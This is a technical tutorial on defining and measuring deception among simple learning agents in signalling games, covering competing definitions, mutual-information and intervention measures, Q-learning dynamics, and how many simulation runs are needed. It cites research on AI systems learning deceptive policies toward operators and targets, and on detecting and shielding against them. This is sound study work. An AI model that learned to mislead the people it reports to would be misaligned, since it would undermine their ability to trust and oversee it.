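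The definition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who sees 99% of balls correctly does not deceive a player by making a wrong call that the umpire believes. A submarine that truthfully sends the location of a minefield does not deceive the receiver if noise garbles the message, because the sender never intended the false belief. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that a continuous scale may measure deception more precisely than all-or-nothing beliefs.

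In cheap talk, a sender's only reason to prefer one message to another is its effect on the receiver's action. Any message that changes that action therefore passes the test for intention, and whether it counts as deception depends almost entirely on the conditions about belief.

An earlier definition by the same researchers did not require intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines a sender as having an incentive to deceive if, at equilibrium, it has an incentive to influence the target that would disappear if the target could observe the relevant fact, and the target acts differently from how it would if it did observe that fact. This definition is broad. In one example, an AI system earns points for predicting precisely where a diamond is, in coordinates that its human operator cannot understand, and it has an incentive to deceive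 the operator purely as a side effect. In another, an agent withholds an intelligence report that it has not itself read. Ward and colleagues call this generality both a strength and a weakness. It suits someone who needs assurance that a system is not deceptive in any way, but "deception" then includes much that most people would call unhelpfulness.

The 2023 definition is precise enough for a program to check. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote a program that goes through every setting of a game and checks the definition's conditions in each. They ran it on the war game and on a second game, in which the sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and the target bets on it. One time in ten, the sender earns more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). An unconstrained sender learned a deceptive policy in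 both games.

Sahbane and colleagues then tried two remedies. One removed the sender's influence on the target during training. This made the sender honest in the war game, but in the betting game it learned nothing, because influencing the target was its only way to score. The other, called shielding, rejected any policy that failed the check, and the sender found the best honest policy in both games. They note that both games are easy to solve on paper, that the target's policy never changed, and that an exhaustive check may be impractical for anything much larger.

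### Where the definitions disagree

The third test case, alongside the mating game and the war game, is the 70% version of the two-box game. It uses the equilibrium in which the sender lies only in the hostile 30% of rounds and the receiver follows every signal.

| Case | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amphibious female sends the shared signal | Deceptive | Not misleading | No false belief |
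| A weak signaller defends, as strong ones do | Not misleading | Not misleading | Deceptive |
| In a hostile round, the sender signals "left" when the prize is on the right | Deceptive | Depends on the list of states | Deceptive |

In the war game, every signaller defends, so the opponent learns nothing from the signal. The probability of "strong" stays at 0.9 after the signal, and *I*(*m*, *q*) is zero. Skyrms's definition compares the receiver's probabilities before and after the signal, while Ward and colleagues compare the target's action with what it would do if it knew the truth. The opponent would have made the same error without the signal, and the weak signaller only avoided correcting it. Whether to call that deception or concealment is partly a matter of taste, but counting it as deception will greatly increase the amount a study reports.

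Whether the false signal in the two-box case counts as misleading depends on how the states are defined. If the states are just "left" and "right", the signal lowers the probability of the true one from 0.5 to 0.3, which is plainly misleading. If the state also includes the kind of round, a well-informed receiver can correctly infer from the signal "left" that either the prize is on the left and the round is friendly, or the prize is on the right and the round is hostile. The probability of the true combination doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30, and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98.

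Mimicry in nature has the same structure. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes a hypothetical predator that copies its prey's mating flash until the prey have adapted to it. If mates and predators both send the flash, it no longer favours either hypothesis, and the post raises the question of whether the predator is still deceiving anyone. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that it is not, in order to keep their definition tidy. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of a signal's content, under which the mimic does mislead. Skyrms's definition needs no change to count the mimic as deceptive, because the signal raises the probability of a false combination, "left and friendly", from 0.35 to 0.70. This result depends on the same clause that made his definition too broad for the mating game.

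For agents this simple, researchers usually need to claim only *functional deception*, meaning a signal that misleads the receiver and persists because it benefits the sender. They can test separately whether the signal misleads the receiver and whether it persists because it benefits the sender, and they need to publish the list of states with the result.

### Conflict produces vagueness

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, conflicting interests don't give the receiver false beliefs, though people often assume they do. The receiver's strategy is a best response to what the sender actually does, so it interprets each message correctly. This is why a larger bias in the Crawford and Sobel game makes messages vaguer but not false.

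Averaging *I*(*m*, *q*) for the true state over all rounds gives the *mutual information* between state and message, which can never be negative. A receiver that interprets signals correctly can move away from the truth in particular rounds, but on average it moves towards the truth or stays where it was.

A signal can keep misleading only if something else is true of the receiver, for example that it learns slowly. Suppose the two agents have played the friendly two-box game until the receiver's urn for signal A holds 101 balls for "left" and one for "right". The programmer then makes the game hostile, and the sender swaps its signals at once. The receiver opens the left box after almost every A, finds nothing, and leaves its urn unchanged. It learns only when it draws "right", at first about once in a hundred tries. It needs 100 such successes to balance the urn, which takes an average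 of about 624 rounds with signal A. Throughout that time the sender earns more than it would by babbling.

The receiver may also have the wrong model of the sender. Suppose that in the 70% game the receiver can decline to open a box and take 0.8 points for certain. A receiver that knows the share of hostile rounds will decline, because following the signal earns only 0.7 points on average. A receiver that assumes every sender is friendly expects a full point, so it follows the signal. A sender that can model how its receiver updates could exploit such mistakes on purpose, but this requires a more capable agent than an urn learner.

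Finally, liars may be too rare for the receiver to gain by ignoring messages. In the betting game of Sahbane and colleagues, a target that always follows the deceptive sender is right nine times in ten, compared with one time in three if it guesses. The target does best to keep believing the sender even if it knows these odds exactly. This kind of deception can last indefinitely, whereas deception that depends on the receiver learning slowly ends once the receiver catches up.

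### Measuring messages and beliefs

A simulation can record the state, the signal, the action and both payoffs in every round. Mutual information comes from the first two:

*I*(state; message) = Σ *P*(*q*, *m*) log₂ [*P*(*q*, *m*) / (*P*(*q*) *P*(*m*))].

In the 70% game, the prize is on the left and the signal is A in 35% of rounds, and the prize is on the right and the signal is B in another 35%. The two mismatched combinations take 15% each. If signal and state were independent, all four would take 25%. The matched combinations are therefore 1.4 times as common as chance would make them and the mismatched ones 0.6 times, so the mutual information is

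0.7 × log₂ 1.4 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119 bits.

With two equally likely states, the mutual information between state and signal is at most 1 bit. A sender that always tells the truth scores 1 bit, and so does one that always reverses its signals, because a receiver could learn to read either perfectly. Mutual information therefore measures how much a receiver could learn from a message, not whether the sender is honest. It also depends on the time window. A sender that tells the truth for the first half of a run and reverses its signals for the second scores 1 bit in each half but zero over the whole run.

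The two terms in the calculation also give the shift for a single round. An honest signal raises the probability of the true location from 0.5 to 0.7, a shift of 0.49 bits towards the truth, while a false signal lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, a shift of 0.74 bits away.

These shifts assume an ideal listener that knows the sender's policy. A learner with urns may be far from ideal, and it has no explicit probabilities to inspect. The best substitute is its behaviour, measured by the probabilities *r* and *s* that it opens the left box after A and after B. The formula for the original box game then provides a test, because the receiver finds the prize less than half of the time only if *p* − *q* and *r* − *s* have opposite signs, which means it is reading the signals backwards. For the slow learner just after the switch, *p* − *q* is −1. If its two urns mirror each other, *r* − *s* is about 0.98,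 and it finds the prize 1% of the time. Vague signals could not produce this result, because a receiver that found them useless could ignore them and be right half of the time.

### Opening, closing and scrambling the channel

Payoffs give a second kind of evidence. A researcher can run the game with the channel open, with no channel, and with each message replaced by a random one before it arrives. It also helps to add a condition in which the program corrects every false signal. For the 70% game, with a receiver that follows what it gets, the average results per round are:

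| Condition | Receiver | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False signals corrected | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The false signals raise the sender's score by 0.3 points per round and lower the receiver's by the same amount. Whether the sender gains "at the expense of the receiver" depends on what the receiver's score is compared with. The receiver does worse than it would with full honesty, which is Skyrms's baseline, but better than it would with silence. The slow learner, however, would do better with silence, since its score rises from 0.01 to 0.5 when the channel is scrambled.

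Interventions like these matter because a message can carry plenty of information without affecting the agent that receives it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what another agent does. They trained pairs of small neural networks on games with two, four or eight actions per player and payoffs that changed every round and were visible to both agents. The agents exchanged messages without penalty and then acted at the same time.

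Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can be related to its own actions without communicating anything to other agents. In their smallest game, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. When they repeated the training with every message scrambled before delivery, so that no message could affect anyone, the figure was still about 0.20 and the average reward hardly changed (1.42 compared with 1.43).

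They also changed the message in each of 1,000 test games and measured how much the other agent's action probabilities shifted. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the message made essentially no difference. The other agent could already predict its partner's action from the payoffs, so the message was redundant.

The correlation arose because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action, and those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action. Even an untrained output layer for messages reproduced the pattern. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks, the figure fell to 0.03. Urn learners have no shared layers, but a programmer can recreate the problem by marking each ball with both a message and an action, because a successful action then reinforces whatever message is on the same ball.

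Messages and actions can be uncorrelated even when the receiver is listening. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces its move, and the other does best to copy that move in half of the games and do the opposite in the rest. The second agent depends on every message, but across all games each message precedes each action equally often, so the correlation is zero. Lowe and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the message within one game and measuring the effect on the action. In the two-box game, this effect is *r* − *s*, which can be read directly from the receiver's table.

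They also warn against cutting the channel only at test time. A neural network that has always received messages may fail when they are replaced with zeros, even if the messages never meant anything, so the comparison should use agents trained without a channel from the start. Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward with a channel as sufficient evidence of communication. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because the extra capacity that comes with a channel might help an agent learn even if it communicates nothing. Training with scrambled messages addresses both problems, since the network stays the same size and the messages carry no information.

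### Results that only look like deception

Random exploration is the most common cause of false positives when measuring deception. If an honest sender picks one of its two signals at random in 10% of rounds, 5% of its signals will be false. Measuring again with learning and exploration switched off controls for this. Checking where the false signals occur also helps, because exploration spreads them evenly over friendly and hostile rounds, while a sender that has learned to deceive sends them mainly where they increase its reward.

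Babbling can look even more deceptive. If the researcher has decided that A means "left", a babbling sender "lies" half of the time, though its signals have no meaning and the receiver ignores them. Checking that *r* − *s* differs from zero rules this out. In small samples, even random messages show some mutual information by chance. In the four-action games of Lowe and colleagues, random messages scored 0.008 over 1,000 games. A researcher can find the level that chance alone produces by shuffling the recorded messages among the rounds and recalculating.

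A leftover convention is harder to spot. Suppose a change in the payoffs gives the sender a reason to stop using a misleading signal, but the sender has built up so many balls for that signal that it keeps using it for thousands of rounds. The signal still misleads, but past rewards sustain it rather than present ones. Longer training will show whether the sender eventually stops using it. If the researcher suspects the receiver's habits instead, training a fresh receiver against the current sender will show whether the signal can still mislead a receiver that has not learned the old code.

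The remaining explanation for false signals is plain error. The pairs that Hu and colleagues described settle on an imperfect code and keep failing, although both agents gain from success. A sender with a noisy view of the state, like the umpire, will also send false signals. With language models, a researcher who misreads a message can produce the same pattern. To control for error, researchers can give the sender a perfect view of the state and rerun the game with payoffs that reward both agents for success. If false signals are just as common when the sender has nothing to gain from them, they are mistakes.

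## Choosing a learning rule and following it through a run

The urn receiver that kept trusting a signal after the game turned hostile needed an average of 624 rounds to catch up, mostly because balls never leave the urns. A receiver with a different learning rule can catch up with the same sender in fewer than ten rounds. The learning rule also affects whether play ever settles down, but two recent studies of the Crawford and Sobel game that use the same rule reach different conclusions about whether it does.

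### The Q-learning update

A Q-learner keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of what action *a* pays in situation *s*. After each round it takes the one estimate it has just tested and moves it part of the way towards the reward *r* that it received:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α(*r* − old *Q*).

The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If α is 0.2, a reward of 1 moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.6. The full version of the rule adds a term for future rewards, but researchers usually drop it for games like these, where one round doesn't affect the next.

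This rule gives older rewards less weight, whereas an urn model weights all past rewards equally. A reward that arrived *n* updates ago has a weight of α(1 − α)*ⁿ* in the current estimate, so with α at 0.1 its weight falls below 1% within 23 updates.

The update doesn't determine how the agent chooses. Under one common method, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with some small probability, the *exploration rate* ε, it picks an action at random. Under the other, called *softmax*, better estimates get higher probabilities:

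*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/τ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. The *temperature* τ controls how much the agent experiments. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the better action 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.05. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on these probabilities as dividing the temperature by ten, so a modeller who rescales the payoffs has also changed the amount of exploration.

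### Ten rounds by hand

Take the hostile two-box game, and suppose the receiver has come from a long spell of friendly play in which every signal was true. To keep the arithmetic short, let each agent treat the two boxes alike. The sender then has two estimates, one for sending a true signal and one for sending a false one, and both start at 0.5. The receiver has an estimate of 1 for following the signal and 0 for opening the other box. Both agents use α = 0.2 and τ = 0.2. This is one possible sequence:

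| Round | Signal | Receiver | Sender's reward | Sender's estimates (true, false) | Receiver's estimates (follow, reverse) | Chance that the receiver follows next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 99% |
| 1 | True | Follows | 0 | 0.40, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 99% |
| 2 | False | Follows | 1 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.00 | 98% |
| 3 | False | Follows | 1 | 0.40, 0.68 | 0.64, 0.00 | 96% |
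| 4 | False | Follows | 1 | 0.40, 0.74 | 0.51, 0.00 | 93% |
| 5 | False | Follows | 1 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.41, 0.00 | 89% |
| 6 | False | Reverses | 0 | 0.40, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.20 | 74% |
| 7 | False | Follows | 1 | 0.40, 0.71 | 0.33, 0.20 | 65% |
| 8 | False | Reverses | 0 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.33, 0.36 | 46% |
| 9 | False | Reverses | 0 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.33, 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | False | Reverses | 0 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.33, 0.59 | 21% |

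In round 2 the sender tries a false signal and earns a point, so its estimate of a false signal's value rises from 0.50 to 0.60. By the end of round 5 it chooses false signals 88% of the time. Each lie reduces the receiver's remaining trust by a fifth. That trust, shown in the last column, falls from 0.99 to 0.21, and it equals the average number of points a lie earns.

The sender reacts late. After round 8 a lie succeeds less than half of the time, but the sender's estimate for lying is still 0.57 and it still lies 70% of the time. Only after round 10 does that estimate drop below its estimate for telling the truth. By then the receiver reverses what it hears in 79% of rounds, so a true signal would usually mislead it. The sender therefore moves towards honesty for the same reason it moved towards lying. The receiver then begins to adapt in the other direction, and the two strategies cycle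 around the babbling equilibrium.

The result is very different if the receiver never explores and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its estimate for following shrinks with each lie, to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, but always stays above 0, its estimate for the alternative it has never tried. The receiver therefore keeps believing the lies forever. If the modeller had started the untried estimate at 0.3 instead of 0, the receiver would have switched after six lies. Somebody could easily publish the first version as a case of permanent deception, although the payoffs are the same in both.

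### Urns and policy gradients

Researchers call the basic urn rule *Roth-Erev reinforcement*. As the counts grow, each new round has less effect on an agent's behavior. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) reports that resetting the accumulated rewards often helped agents escape from poor codes.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust action probabilities directly, without estimating the reward from each action. In the simplest one, REINFORCE, the agent keeps a preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with softmax. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it raises its preference for *a* by α*r*(1 − *P*(*a*)) and lowers its preference for every other action *b* by α*rP*(*b*).

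Suppose each type of learner starts out equally likely to lie or tell the truth, then lies once and earns a point. The probability of lying next time is 67% for the urn learner with one ball of each kind, 62% for the Q-learner with the settings above, and 55% for REINFORCE with α = 0.2 and a temperature of 1. If the lie earns nothing, the Q-learner's probability drops to 38%, while the other two stay at 50%. Basic urn learners and basic REINFORCE agents learn from a failed lie only indirectly, by being rewarded for something else later. (Many policy-gradient methods compare each reward with an average, which removes this difference.)

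Q-learners have their own characteristic failure, which Bhatt and Buro (2021) observed in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*. They trained pairs of Q-learners on games in which both agents always receive the same payoff. In one game with three states, the best action for the second state had only a slightly higher payoff than a safer action, which lost little if the receiver had misread the message. In some runs the receiver settled on the safer action for both the second and third states. The sender then had little reason to distinguish those states, and without distinct messages the receiver had no reason to change. Bhatt and Buro found similar failures across 1,000 random payoff tables of the same size. They also found that a receiver trained with REINFORCE learned more slowly than one trained with Q-learning.

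These agents had identical interests, so vague messages from a pair of Q-learners are weak evidence of a conflict of interest.

### Two Q-learners with a conflict of interest

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let two Q-learners play the Crawford and Sobel game. The state takes one of six values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.2 apart. The sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven actions, spaced 0.1 apart. Both agents use a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature that starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.0005% per round.

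That schedule is slow, but it greatly changes how strongly an agent favours better actions. If two actions' payoffs differ by 0.01, which is what the receiver loses by missing the state by 0.1, the agent is at first 1.1 times as likely to choose the better one. After a million rounds, it is more than two million times as likely to do so.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. They stopped a run once both agents' policies had changed by less than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row, with a limit of ten million rounds. Every run met this condition, usually within a million rounds. Policies can stop changing without reaching an equilibrium, as with the receiver that never explores, so they checked whether either agent could have gained by changing its final policy while the other's stayed fixed. For most levels of bias, neither could. The exceptions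 were near the bias at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium and the bias at which babbling becomes the only one, where the average possible gain was still at most about 0.00085.

The measure of information was the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes, which is mutual information scaled to run from 0 to 1. Information fell as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and they tended to settle on the less informative one once the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

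The agents did less well at low bias. With states 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but the agents were fully honest only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already switched to the vaguer code that is the best available just above 0.1. The payoffs would have supported honesty up to 0.1, so the learning process caused its earlier loss.

Condorelli and Furlan found that information still fell as bias increased when they changed the learning rate, the speed at which exploration faded, the numbers of states, messages and actions, or the shape of the losses. The direction of the effect is therefore a good prediction, but the exact amount of information at a given bias was less robust.

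One variation, in which low states were more likely than high ones, produced something closer to deception. The receiver ended up with less than its babbling payoff and the sender with more. The receiver cannot do worse than babbling in equilibrium, because it could ignore the messages and collect the babbling payoff. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that several of the receiver's actions were tied for best. A rerun with more finely spaced actions would test that. Without an explanation, the result is hard to treat as evidence that Q-learners can manipulate one another.

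### A sender that learns and a receiver that keeps up

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) keeps the Q-learning sender but replaces the receiver with one that knows the sender's current policy. After each message, the receiver chooses the average of the states that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities. This receiver is meant to represent people who learn how an algorithm behaves faster than the algorithm changes, such as hosts on a rental platform that suggests prices. Having only one learner in the game also let Calvano and colleagues prove theorems about the long run.

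When the bias is zero, babbling does not last. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than elsewhere. The receiver moves its response to that message slightly towards 0.2. The sender then gets a higher reward for using the message in state 0.2 and a lower one for using it in distant states, so it uses the message even more often in state 0.2 and less often in distant states.

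Calvano and colleagues proved that the process can settle only on codes with three properties:

- Each message covers an unbroken stretch of states.
- The middle state shares its messages with no other state.
- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

With 21 states, the worst code that satisfies all three reveals the middle state and divides the ten states on each side into groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest groups at the ends. Even this code achieves 98% of the possible surplus, which is the gain from full honesty over babbling. In 2,000 simulated runs, half starting from babbling and half from full honesty, scores ranged from 98.0% to 99.7%.

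The 98% figure is a share of payoffs. By the measure Condorelli and Furlan use, the same worst code removes only about 68% of the uncertainty about the state. Confusing two neighbouring states barely reduces the players' payoffs, but it lowers the mutual information as much as confusing two distant ones. A reader who compared 98% from one study with 68% from another might mistakenly think the studies had found different behaviour.

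### How exploration distorts messages

None of those runs ended in full honesty, although it was the best outcome for both players and half of the runs started there. Exploration prevented it. Suppose the sender reports the state honestly 90% of the time and picks one of the 21 messages at random the other 10%. If the message is "0.05", there is a 10% chance that it was picked at random, in which case the receiver's best guess is 0.5. The receiver therefore chooses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. After "0" it chooses 0.05.

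A sender that sees 0.05 and is rewarded most when the receiver chooses 0.05 now does best to report "0", exaggerating to correct for the receiver's caution. Both players are rewarded for the same outcome and the false report helps them both, so it is not deception under any of the definitions that require the sender to mislead the receiver. A program that detected deception by counting mismatches between state and message would still count it.

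Once the sender reports "0" in both states, the two states have merged into a group. Similar groups form elsewhere, and the largest are near the ends of the range, where the receiver's caution distorts its choice the most. In this example, exaggeration at 0.05 starts to benefit the sender when random messages exceed about 5% of the total. The final exploration rate in the simulations was far lower, at 0.1%, but the temperature started high, so the agents could form groups early. Those groups are also stable when exploration is rare, so they can persist after the temperature falls. Measuring the final policy with exploration switched off would not show whether early exploration caused the distortion, because the distortion is by then part of the policy.

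Lowering the temperature very slowly to a very low final value nearly always led to full honesty in the simulations without a bias. In those with a bias, lowering it slowly left the sender worse off.

### Conflict without an equilibrium

Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 states, no equilibrium is a stable outcome once the bias exceeds 0.025, the point at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium. Their argument depends on unused messages. A biased sender groups states together, so it normally needs fewer messages than it has. It sends the spare ones only when it explores, which it does equally in every state, so the receiver responds to them with 0.5. If the bias is 0.1, a sender that sees 0.4 wants the receiver to choose 0.5, and any spare message achieves that. The sender discovers this by exploring and starts to use the message, and the equilibrium breaks down. The sender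 could use every message by assigning several to the same group of states, but then any small difference in how often it uses them grows until the arrangement collapses.

A theorem of this kind shows only that play never settles, so Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2 to find out what happens instead. The sender lumped the highest states together and kept changing its messages for the rest. In each lower state, it learned to send the message for a higher state, because that made the receiver choose a higher number. The receiver adjusted, and the sender exaggerated again. Eventually the lowest message fell out of use, the receiver came to treat it as uninformative, and the sender started using it again in the middle states. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

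At any moment, these changing messages were almost fully honest about the lower states. Both players earned more than in the best static equilibrium, which in the continuous version of the game has only two cells at either bias. The bound on the number of cells applies to equilibria, and the cycling sender never reaches one, although Garrido-Merchán describes the bound as a hard limit that no architecture can exceed.

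The sender in these cycles constantly inflates its reports, but the receiver always knows the current code, so it discounts them correctly. Calvano and colleagues proved that their results still hold for a receiver that learns, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They only conjecture that with a slower receiver, communication would become less informative and might collapse into babbling.

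### Why one study converges and the other cycles

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Both agents, at the same rate | The sender; the receiver always best-responds |
| Exploration at the end of a run | Fades towards zero | Stays slightly above zero |
| Number of states | 6 | 21 |
| Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Long-run behaviour under conflict | Usually an equilibrium | Cycles |
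| Effect of slower-fading exploration under conflict | Closer to the best equilibrium | Eventually lower payoffs for the sender |

The treatment of spare messages probably explains much of the difference. A receiver that best-responds always recalculates its response to a spare message, and that response gives the sender a reason to use the message in some state. A Q-learning receiver updates its response to a message only when it receives that message. As exploration fades, the sender stops sending spare messages, so the receiver's estimates for them stop changing. Condorelli and Furlan noticed that when they gave the sender more messages than it needed, the receiver learned to respond to the redundant ones in ways that didn't encourage the sender to use them.

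But the two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. A more decisive experiment would keep the 21 states and the bias fixed, and test each type of receiver both with exploration that fades to zero and with exploration that levels off above zero.

Careful studies of nearly the same game have accurately reported both that Q-learning agents converge to equilibrium and that they never settle. Neither result establishes how Q-learning behaves in general, let alone how learning does. If someone studies deception with one algorithm and one schedule, the results may be specific to that combination.

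A comparison of four algorithms suggests where this risk is greatest. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested them on small games with two types of sender, two signals and two actions. Three of the algorithms adjust the players' probabilities using exact expected payoffs: projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent, and optimistic mirror ascent, which also uses a prediction of the next step. The fourth, PPO, is a widely used policy-gradient method that learns from sampled rounds. They ran each algorithm with 50 random seeds from starting points near the equilibrium and another 50 from starting points across the whole range.

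When the only equilibrium was strict, meaning that any player who changed action would be worse off, all four methods reached it in practically every run. In another game, the only equilibrium was mixed, with one type of sender always using the same signal and the other type imitating it some of the time. The optimistic method reached this equilibrium in every run, and the other three never did.

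Studies of deception tend to look for occasional imitation. The 20% lying rate in the reporting game with a free checker and the one-in-three bluff in Kuhn poker are also mixed equilibria. In games like these, whether the rate of lying becomes stable may depend on the algorithm.

### Settings to vary before believing a result

**Learning rate.** A high learning rate makes estimates noisy, and more training doesn't reduce the noise. In the reporting game with a 25% checking rate, a Q-learner with α = 0.1 has an estimate for lying that keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Lying and honesty differ by only half a point at that checking rate, and reducing the standard deviation to half a point would require α of roughly 0.003. Condorelli and Furlan simulated learning rates from 0.025 to 0.4 and found that intermediate rates reached equilibrium most often.

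**Exploration schedule.** It is worth trying at least two speeds at which exploration fades and one schedule in which it never reaches zero. Slower fading helped in one of the two cheap-talk studies and hurt in the other, so a long exploration period is not a reassurance. If the lying rate changes with the schedule, the stated result should include the schedule.

**Starting values** made no difference to Condorelli and Furlan's results, but in Calvano and colleagues' simulations without bias, the median run scored 98.6% after starting from babbling and 99.5% after starting from honesty. In Sahitaj and colleagues' games with two different honest codes, the starting point determined which code the agents adopted. In their improved method, Bhatt and Buro deliberately started the sender's estimates at −2, to discourage it from trying new messages, and the receiver's at +2, to encourage it to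 try every action. Filling both tables with zeros also affects exploration, since zero is a good score in a game of losses and a bad one in a game of gains.

In the ten-round example, four lies cut the receiver's estimate for following by more than half. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, it takes 14 lies, and with 0.01 it takes 69. The length of a successful deception is roughly inversely proportional to the receiver's learning rate, so the modeller largely determines it in advance by setting that rate. It is much safer to claim that deception lasts longer when the receiver learns more slowly than to claim that it lasts for 69 rounds.

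**Length of run.** Sahitaj and colleagues also tried a version of the mixed game with four types, signals and actions. After 2,000 rounds, none of the optimistic learners that started near the equilibrium had reached it. With a limit of 12,000 rounds, all of these learners reached it, typically after about 6,000. Rounds are also not always comparable between algorithms. In the same experiments, one round of PPO contained 512 plays of the game and 16 updates for each agent, while a round of the other methods was a single exact step.

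## Running thousands of independent simulations

The 70% version of the two-box game has one equilibrium in which the receiver trusts the sender and another in which both agents babble. If a researcher trains one pair of agents and they end up babbling, the run shows that learning can lead to babbling, but not whether it usually does or does so only once in fifty runs. Many runs with different random seeds show how often each outcome occurs and make rare outcomes more likely to appear. They also let the researcher compare settings or rules without mistaking chance differences for real effects.

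Repeating a simulation adds information only if the seed changes. *GzDRL* (2026) tested this on a simulated hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while five runs with different seeds produced curves that varied widely.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a run counts as deceptive if the sender is still misleading the receiver at the end, and a fraction *p* of *n* runs are deceptive. The 95% margin of error is about

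1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 20% of runs are deceptive, the estimated rate has a 95% margin of error of 7.8 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.8 with 10,000, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

This formula fails when no run is deceptive, because it then gives a margin of zero. If each run has probability *p* of being deceptive, the chance that none of *n* runs is deceptive is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A researcher who sees no deception in 1,000 runs can therefore rule out a rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. By the same equation, an outcome with probability *p* needs about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so a one-in-a-thousand outcome needs about 3,000.

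Most reinforcement-learning experiments use far fewer runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review, gives 5 to 20 as the typical range. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues say that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few. One of their examples is DQN, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, on a navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs went very badly, so a set of ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of these. They found that 30 runs were enough to estimate the average, but by the same arithmetic, a set of that size would still include no bad runs about a fifth of the time.

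Comparing two settings usually takes more runs than measuring one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, works this out for a σ of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per setting, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Yes-or-no outcomes vary far more. When 20% of runs are deceptive, σ is 40 points, and detecting a drop from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 runs per setting.

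### When the average describes no run

Suppose half of the runs of a two-box game end with a sender that always tells the truth and half with one that always lies. The average lying rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 3 points for 1,000 runs. No sender in these runs lies half of the time, though a reader would naturally picture one that does. A babbling sender does give false signals half of the time, so the same average could come from 1,000 runs that all ended in babbling. More runs would make the average more precise but wouldn't help tell these cases apart.

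The scores of real learners can cluster around more than one value. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, the average score was about −425. The most common score was around −450, and a smaller group of agents scored around −250.

The clearest way to report such results is a histogram of the runs, with the share of runs in each cluster and the average within it. A confidence interval around the overall average is a poor substitute. When the behaviour of individual agents matters, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains, with a stated confidence, a given share of all the agents the algorithm would produce, such as 90%. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink towards zero width as runs accumulate. But if one cluster lies 0% of the time and another 100%, the tolerance interval would cover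 the whole scale, so the histogram is still necessary.

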